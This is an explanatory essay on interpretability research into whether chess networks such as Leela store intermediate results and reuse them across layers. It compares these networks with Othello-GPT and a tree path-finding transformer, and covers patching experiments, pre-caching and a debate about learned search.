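The pre-cached part is positive for tiles with no immediate use. Training therefore favours storing some information about the board at a token because later tokens will read it, which supports the idea that the network carries part of the board forward. But the shared part is probably larger, so much of this information may be there only because the same weights compute useful colours at other tokens. The experiment measures how the representation formed and does not identify the heads that read it in the trained network.

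## Whether the networks store results and use them again

To judge whether the chess networks also hold results for later use, as Othello-GPT may do, it helps to separate five claims, each stronger than the one before:

1. The network represents a future move, or some other intermediate result, at a token position.
2. An attention head reads it from there.
3. What the head reads affects the output.
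4. Several readers use the same stored result.
5. The network combines stored results step by step, as a search does.

Cutting a link can show that the network uses the information a head reads without showing what that information is, so researchers sometimes know that information is used before they know what it is.

The table compares the known cases with the five claims. Its last row describes a small transformer that finds paths through trees. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) traces this transformer's stored results in detail, so the model is a useful comparison.

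| Case | Stored | Read | Affects the output | Several readers | Combined in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T82, 3rd move | A probe finds its target square in 92% of puzzles | L12H12 links it to the 1st move's target | Cutting the link lowers the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles | Piece-movement heads read the same square, perhaps for other facts | No direct evidence |
| T82, 5th move | A probe finds it less often | L12H12, in some kinds of line | Patching its target square matters in most kinds of line | Two squares read it in set 11223 | Possible through a later head |
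| T82, forgotten puzzles | A probe finds the 3rd move in up to 79% | L12H12 and L13H3 | Yes, but another move wins | No direct evidence | No direct evidence |
| BT4, knight sacrifice on g6 | Rook-attack features on h4 | A unit in layer 14 | No figure for this link | No direct evidence | No direct evidence |
| Othello-GPT | Disc colours at earlier tokens | Traced in one example | Editing the colours changes the predicted moves | Unclear | One example, in the third layer |
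| Tree path-finder | A probe recovers partial paths | The last token reads them | Yes, on long paths | No direct evidence for the partial paths | Yes |

For T82, the selected puzzles support the first three claims fairly well. The last two are much less certain and depend partly on the layer where each read happens.

### Why reads in one layer cannot form a chain

All heads in a layer run at once, so a head cannot use the output of any head in that layer, including its own output at other squares.

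This matters for set 11223. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* reports that in this set, L12H12 carries information from the 5th move's target square to the target squares of the 3rd and 1st moves, and a little from the 3rd move's target to the 1st's. In the invented line used earlier, the targets of the 5th, 3rd and 1st moves are h7, h4 and g6. This pattern may look like a chain in which a result passes from h7 to h4 and then to g6.

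Write x for the vectors that enter layer 12, A(g6, h4) for the entry through which g6 reads from h4, and V for the matrix that turns a vector into what the head writes. Leaving out the other squares, L12H12 writes

to h4: A(h4, h7) V x(h7)

to g6: A(g6, h4) V x(h4) + A(g6, h7) V x(h7)

The vector x(h4) in the second line dates from before h4 received anything from h7 in this layer. A chain would need a term that contains both A(g6, h4) and A(h4, h7), and there is none. Such a term can first appear in layer 13. If a head there has an entry B(g6, h4) and a matrix W, its output at g6 includes

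B(g6, h4) W A(h4, h7) V x(h7)

This ignores the rescaling and the feed-forward step between the two reads, which can change the information but not the order of events.

A made-up example shows the difference between using h4's value in the same layer and in the next one. Suppose the matrices leave numbers unchanged, and h7, h4 and g6 hold 10, 2 and 0. In layer 12, h4 attends to h7 with a weight of 0.5, so its value rises to 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 7. In the same layer, g6 attends to h7 with a weight of 0.4 and to h4 with a weight of 0.3. It receives 0.4 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 4.6, because the layer uses h4's old value of 2. If g6 then attends to h4 with a weight of 0.6 in layer 13, it receives 0.6 × 7 = 4.2, of which 3 came from h7 through h4.

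A relay that starts with L12H12 therefore needs a head in layer 13 or 14 to finish it. L13H3 is a candidate, because it seems to carry some information from the 3rd move's target to the 1st move's target, and patching it affects the 11223 set, among others. Both halves of a possible relay therefore appear in the same kind of line. But this is an inference from two separate results, and neither shows that L13H3 passes on the information L12H12 delivered.

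Two heads do not necessarily form a chain just because their links share a move. In set 12223, L12H12 links the 5th move to the 3rd, and L12H17, which also matters there, mostly links the 3rd move to the 1st. Both heads are in layer 12, so neither can use the other's output.

The relay could also end with L12H12, if an earlier head brings information from h7 to h4. Piece-movement heads could do this, since many of them connect squares on the same file. Then h4 would already hold the combined result when g6 reads it in layer 12, and we might expect the read from h4 to matter a lot. That read is weaker in set 11223 than in other lines that begin with 112, which is mild evidence against this version.

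The number of layers also limits how far such relays can go. Passing a result from the 7th move to the 5th, then the 3rd, then the 1st takes three reads in three different layers. If L12H12 did the first read, the chain would use all of T82's remaining layers. Cruz found instead that L12H12 sometimes carries a little information directly from the target of the 7th move to the target of the 1st. A direct read uses fewer layers but skips any processing at the squares in between.

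### One square with two readers

Set 11223 also contains the closest thing to a sign of reuse, because g6 and h4 both receive information from h7 through the same head. A head extracts the same value from a square regardless of which square receives it, so g6 and h4 receive the same information from h7, except for the strength of the attention.

This is better evidence than the many reads from the 3rd move's target square in shorter lines. L12H12 carries information from h4 to g6, while the rook heads carry information from h4 to the squares that a rook there would attack. These heads might also be using the same result. But each head extracts only a small part of the vector at h4, so one could read that a rook can land on h4 and another could read which squares it would control from there.

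It is less clear what happens at h4 after it has read from h7. T82 scores the 1st move from the final vectors at g6 and the knight's source square, so information that stays at h4 cannot change that score. If cutting the link from h7 to h4 still lowers the log odds of the 1st move, a later head may have carried the information to g6. But the log odds also depend on the scores of all other legal moves, including moves to h4. If White could play the rook to h4 at once, for example, the cut might raise the score of that premature move, and the knight move would lose probability even though no information had reached g6. The knight move's score before the softmax would distinguish these cases.

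When L12H12 does the same job at different points in a line, the network reuses a method, but it doesn't necessarily use any result twice.

Path patching could test for both a relay and reuse. The technique replaces the signal on one route between two components and leaves the other routes alone. For set 11223, it would work like this:

1. Find an altered board on which the 5th move no longer works, and record what L12H12 carries from h7 to h4 there.
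2. Run the network on the original board. After L12H12 has written its output, make a copy of h4's vector in which the recorded contribution replaces the original one, and pass the copy through layer 12's feed-forward part.
3. Let L13H3 use this copy when g6 reads from h4. Everything else uses the normal vector.
4. Measure how much the raw score of the 1st move changes.

A clear drop in the score would show that it depends on information that travels from h7 through h4 and L13H3 to g6. If the score does not drop, another head might still carry the information from h4 to g6, so the test should cover every head in layers 13 and 14. To test for reuse, researchers would also replace only what L12H12 carries directly from h7 to g6. If each replacement lowers the score by itself, the network uses the result at h7 both directly and after processing at h4.

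### Other explanations for the same reads

The target square of a future move may matter because of the current position. Jenner told Filan that the comparison with other squares makes this unlikely as a general explanation, but the running example shows how hard it is to separate the effects of current and future threats. The pawn that captures on g6 starts on h7, where it shields the king from a rook on h4, so the network has to account for the pawn's departure to represent h4 as a mating square. But a rook on h4 would already attack the pawn on h7, and the piece that the altered board adds on h6 would block that attack too. The vector at h4 could therefore differ between the two boards because of a current threat.

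Another possibility is that L12H12 detects that a sacrifice works or that mate is near, and passes little more than a yes or no to g6, rather than a representation of the 3rd move. This would fit its large effects when the opponent captures the piece that has just moved, and its larger effects in lines that end in mate. The head would still have to link the right squares, so it would rely on earlier layers to identify the follow-up.

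Information can remain readable in the residual stream long after the network has finished with it, which makes it harder to claim that the network is storing that information for reuse. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) describes a simple example in a two-layer transformer. Just before the output, its vectors still contained many input values from earlier positions, which the final output step had to filter out.

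#### Prepared for later or simply left there

Wu and colleagues distinguish two reasons why information computed at an earlier position might be useful at a later one. In "pre-caching", the network computes something that is not needed at the current position because it will be useful later. In the "breadcrumbs" case, what the network computes for the current position also happens to help later. Rofin and colleagues' "pre-cached" training signal in Othello-GPT is based on the same idea.

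To separate the two, Wu and colleagues trained some networks "myopically". Normally, training uses the error at one position to adjust the computation there and at all earlier positions that it read from. Myopic training adjusts only the computation at the position where the error occurs, so it does not train the network to prepare results in advance.

They first used an artificial task in which preparation pays. At each position n, the network receives a random number xₙ and a switch zₙ, which is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. It has to output

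yₙ = zₙ Σ sin(10 xₙ₋ᵢ) + (1 − zₙ) xₙ, with i running from 1 to 10

When the switch is 0, the network repeats the current number. When it is 1, the network needs the sines of the previous ten numbers. The easiest solution is to compute each number's sine once, at that number's own position, even though it is never needed there, and have later positions collect it.

The normally trained networks seem to store results and use them again. After the first layer, a linear probe can read the sine of the current number but not those of earlier numbers. After the second, it can also read all ten earlier sines. With p = 0.01, the normalised error was 0.096, compared with 1.10 after myopic training and the 1.26 that a network would score by always answering zero. The normally trained network computes each sine even though, at that setting, the chance that no later position needs it is 0.99¹⁰, or about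 90%.

Language gave a different result. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, in both ways and measured its prediction loss:

| Training | Loss |
|---|---|
| Normal | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| No access to earlier positions | 5.33 |

The myopic model, which is trained without any incentive to compute features for later positions, keeps about 94% of the benefit of reading earlier positions. Most of the useful information there therefore seems to be breadcrumbs, which are features computed for the current prediction that also help with later ones. In the Pythia models, which range from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, pre-caching (computing features specifically for later predictions) became more important with size.

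These experiments do not carry over directly to Leela, which has no sequence of separate predictions because all 64 squares contribute to the same outputs. But a similar question arises about h4. T82 has to score every legal move on the present board, including moves to h4, and it may compute which pieces can reach that square and what they would attack from there for this purpose. The square g6 could then use the result simply because it is available. Alternatively, training may have shaped the vector at h4 to help g6.

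Puzzles in which the 3rd move is not yet legal could help distinguish these explanations. Leela discards the scores of illegal moves, so scoring that move now would not affect its play. If the network represented the 3rd move as clearly in these puzzles as in others, scoring it as a candidate for the current turn would not explain the representation.

### Look-ahead and search

Jenner uses "look-ahead" in a sense that can involve a single line of play, whereas search requires comparing several. In principle, a network could look ahead without searching by following one promising line and falling back on a usually safe move if that line turned out badly. Jenner strongly suspects that Leela sometimes compares lines.

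The results Jenner and his colleagues published fit more than one algorithm, even for a single line. Jenner explained to Filan that the network might start from an attractive checkmate and look for a move that prepares it, or start from each possible move and evaluate it by its best follow-up. In both cases, information about the 3rd move would have to reach the 1st.

A textbook search values a position s by the best move available in it:

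v(s) = maxₘ [−v(s after m)]

The minus sign is there because a position that is good for one player is bad for the other. Repeating the rule carries a value back one move at a time, with a comparison at every step. A result from the 5th move would reach the 1st only after comparisons at the 4th, 3rd and 2nd. L12H12 instead carries information directly from the 5th move's target to the 1st's, although earlier layers may already have made some of the comparisons.

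The experiments with rival lines don't show whether the networks store and reuse results, because the final softmax alone could make the lines' first moves compete. Lin and colleagues describe the small overlap between the features behind BT4's two leading moves as parallel reasoning. This suggests that BT4 evaluates the two moves mostly separately and makes limited use of shared results.

During a search, chess engines commonly store the value of a position and reuse it when a different order of moves leads to the same position. One could test whether Leela does something similar by using two different first moves that both prepare the same mate. If Leela used one stored result for both moves, patching the mating square should lower both of their raw scores.

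#### The test with composed problems

The user p.b., who had objected in a comment that Leela might only recognise patterns spanning several moves, looked for evidence of this in *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), a post on the forum LessWrong. According to p.b., the important difference between look-ahead and pattern recognition is how they generalise. A real look-ahead algorithm could go through the moves of an unfamiliar combination and evaluate the result, while a network that had learned patterns would need to have seen many versions of each pattern.

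The test uses Leela's estimate of its chances of winning. This estimate should be high if the network chooses the first move of a mating combination because it has found the mate, but it might not be if the network chooses the move from a familiar pattern.

To find unfamiliar positions, p.b. collected 193,704 problems from the website of Schwalbe, the German association for chess composition. Composers design these problems to be surprising and hard to guess. p.b. removed those with unusual rules and checked the solutions with Stockfish, which left 54,424. In many of them, White is winning easily and the challenge is finding the fastest mate, which Leela never learned to do. Only 1,895 problems had a single winning move, and 1,274 of those were mates in fewer than ten moves by White.

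Leela chose the right first move in slightly more than half the problems, but the rest of the results do not look like calculation:

- It solved longer mates more often than shorter ones. People and search engines usually find longer mates harder.
- Its average winning probability was around 40% in the mates it solved, however long they were, and around 30% in those it missed.
- In solved problems, the average winning probability fell to zero when White was far enough behind in material, although White was winning in all of them.

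From this, p.b. concludes that deliberate calculation cannot account for a substantial part of Leela's skill at puzzles, but concedes that the results also fit a mixture in which Leela relies mostly on pattern recognition and look-ahead occasionally helps.

Jenner replied that the problems may be too hard. Leela could then get many first moves right partly by luck, because the moves look natural even to a player who doesn't understand them. He and his colleagues had used their weak-network filter to try to avoid this. In p.b.'s view, such a filter would have invited the opposite complaint, that the puzzles had been chosen because networks are bad at them.

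The length of the mates supports Jenner's point. Counting both players' moves, a mate in four by White ends on the 7th move, which is about as far ahead as Cruz found any effect, and a mate in nine ends on the 17th. A network could miss those mates and still look ahead a shorter distance. The low confidence in short mates is harder to explain this way, since a mate in two ends on the 3rd move.

In Sandmann and colleagues' experiments with Lichess puzzles, T82's average winning probability was 41 percentage points higher in the solved puzzles than in the forgotten ones, about four times the gap in the composed problems. The solved and forgotten puzzles differ in other ways, so finding the solution may not explain the whole gap. But the larger gap suggests that the weak connection between move and evaluation in p.b.'s test depends heavily on the choice of problems.

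Jenner and p.b. disagree less about Leela than the title of the post suggests. Jenner finds it plausible that only a small part of Leela's strength comes from look-ahead and that most of its parameters store knowledge and patterns. He objects to ruling out a larger role based on such specific problems. They differ more on what would count as look-ahead. According to p.b., there should be a point in training when a general algorithm makes much of the stored knowledge unnecessary. As in their earlier exchange, Jenner sees a continuous range, this time from a pure look-up table to a brute-force search.

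One of p.b.'s thought experiments would make the disagreement more concrete. In it, a network learns to predict both the best move and whether there is a forced mate, but one tactical pattern is missing from its examples of forced mates. A network that looks ahead could still play through the moves and recognise the mate at the end. Jenner expects a network would manage this for a very narrow pattern. He is less sure about a broad one, such as all mates on the back rank, and thinks the result would depend on how much computation the two predictions share.

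The composed problems are mainly evidence about search and about how often Leela calculates at all. They do not affect the evidence from patching and ablation, because p.b. did not examine the network's internal activations.

### A network that combines stored results

The tree path-finder provides more complete evidence. Its input lists the connections in a random tree of 16 nodes, then the goal, which is at the end of a branch, and then the root. The network has to output the path from the root to the goal, so at each fork it must pick the branch that leads there. Brinkmann and colleagues used a transformer with 6 layers, one head per layer and 1.2 million parameters, about a ninetieth of T82's size. It produced the whole path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

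The network starts at the goal and climbs towards the root:

1. The first layer joins the two ends of each connection at one token, and copies the goal to the last token.
2. In the next layer, the last token looks for the connection that leads down to the goal, and copies the node above it.
3. Each later layer does the same from the node just reached, and so climbs one more level.

L12H12 cannot form this kind of chain alone, because each layer reads a result that the previous layer wrote. Six layers can climb five levels.

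To test this account, Brinkmann and colleagues replaced a head's output with the output it produced on a different tree that had the same node at the relevant height above the goal. If the head writes that node and nothing else important, the swap should not reduce performance. The network kept nearly all its performance on paths of up to five steps.

A similar swap would help show what L12H12 carries. One could replace its output at g6 with its output there from another puzzle in which a sacrifice on g6 also prepares a rook's mate on h4. If the head carries information about that follow-up, the network should still prefer the sacrifice. If it only indicates that a sacrifice works, its output from any successful sacrifice should have the same effect.

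For longer paths, the tree network also climbs from other nodes at the same time. It stores these partial paths at tokens no longer needed for anything else, such as commas. Brinkmann and colleagues call these register tokens. If the last token holds the path from B through C to the goal, and a register token holds the path from A through E to B, the network can join the two at B. A linear probe recovers the stored paths with an F1 score of 92.8.

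Replacing the contents of the register tokens has no effect when the goal is up to four steps away and almost none at five, but it considerably harms performance at longer distances. The network thus stores partial paths even when it doesn't need them, and a probe alone would not have distinguished these cases from the ones where it does.

On long paths, the network also relies on a rule of thumb that favours nodes with further branches below them. Brinkmann and colleagues analysed only inputs that list the tree's connections from the bottom up, and they do not claim that language models work the same way. They also do not show that the network uses any one partial path for several purposes. The joined connections from the first layer are closer to reuse, because every climb up the tree reads them from the same place.

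Climbing a tree from node to parent never requires a choice, because each node has at most one parent. This procedure is less suited to chess, where a line also depends on what the opponent prefers at every second move.

Depth is a problem in both cases, as it is for Othello-GPT. One solution is to write down intermediate results. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) studies the same kind of path-finding in a one-layer transformer that outputs its steps. The transformer writes the path from the goal to the root and then reverses it, using a longer output instead of more layers. T82 chooses its move in a single pass, so it has no written steps to read back.

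Recurrent networks apply the same layers repeatedly and carry their internal state from one step to the next. In 2024, Garriga-Alonso, Taufeeque and Gleave reported planning behaviour in a recurrent network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto marked squares. Because a recurrent network can reuse a stored result in the same computation at the next step, a single learned rule for passing information back by one move could work for long lines, given enough steps. T82 uses each layer only once, so it would have to learn the rule again in every layer that needed it.
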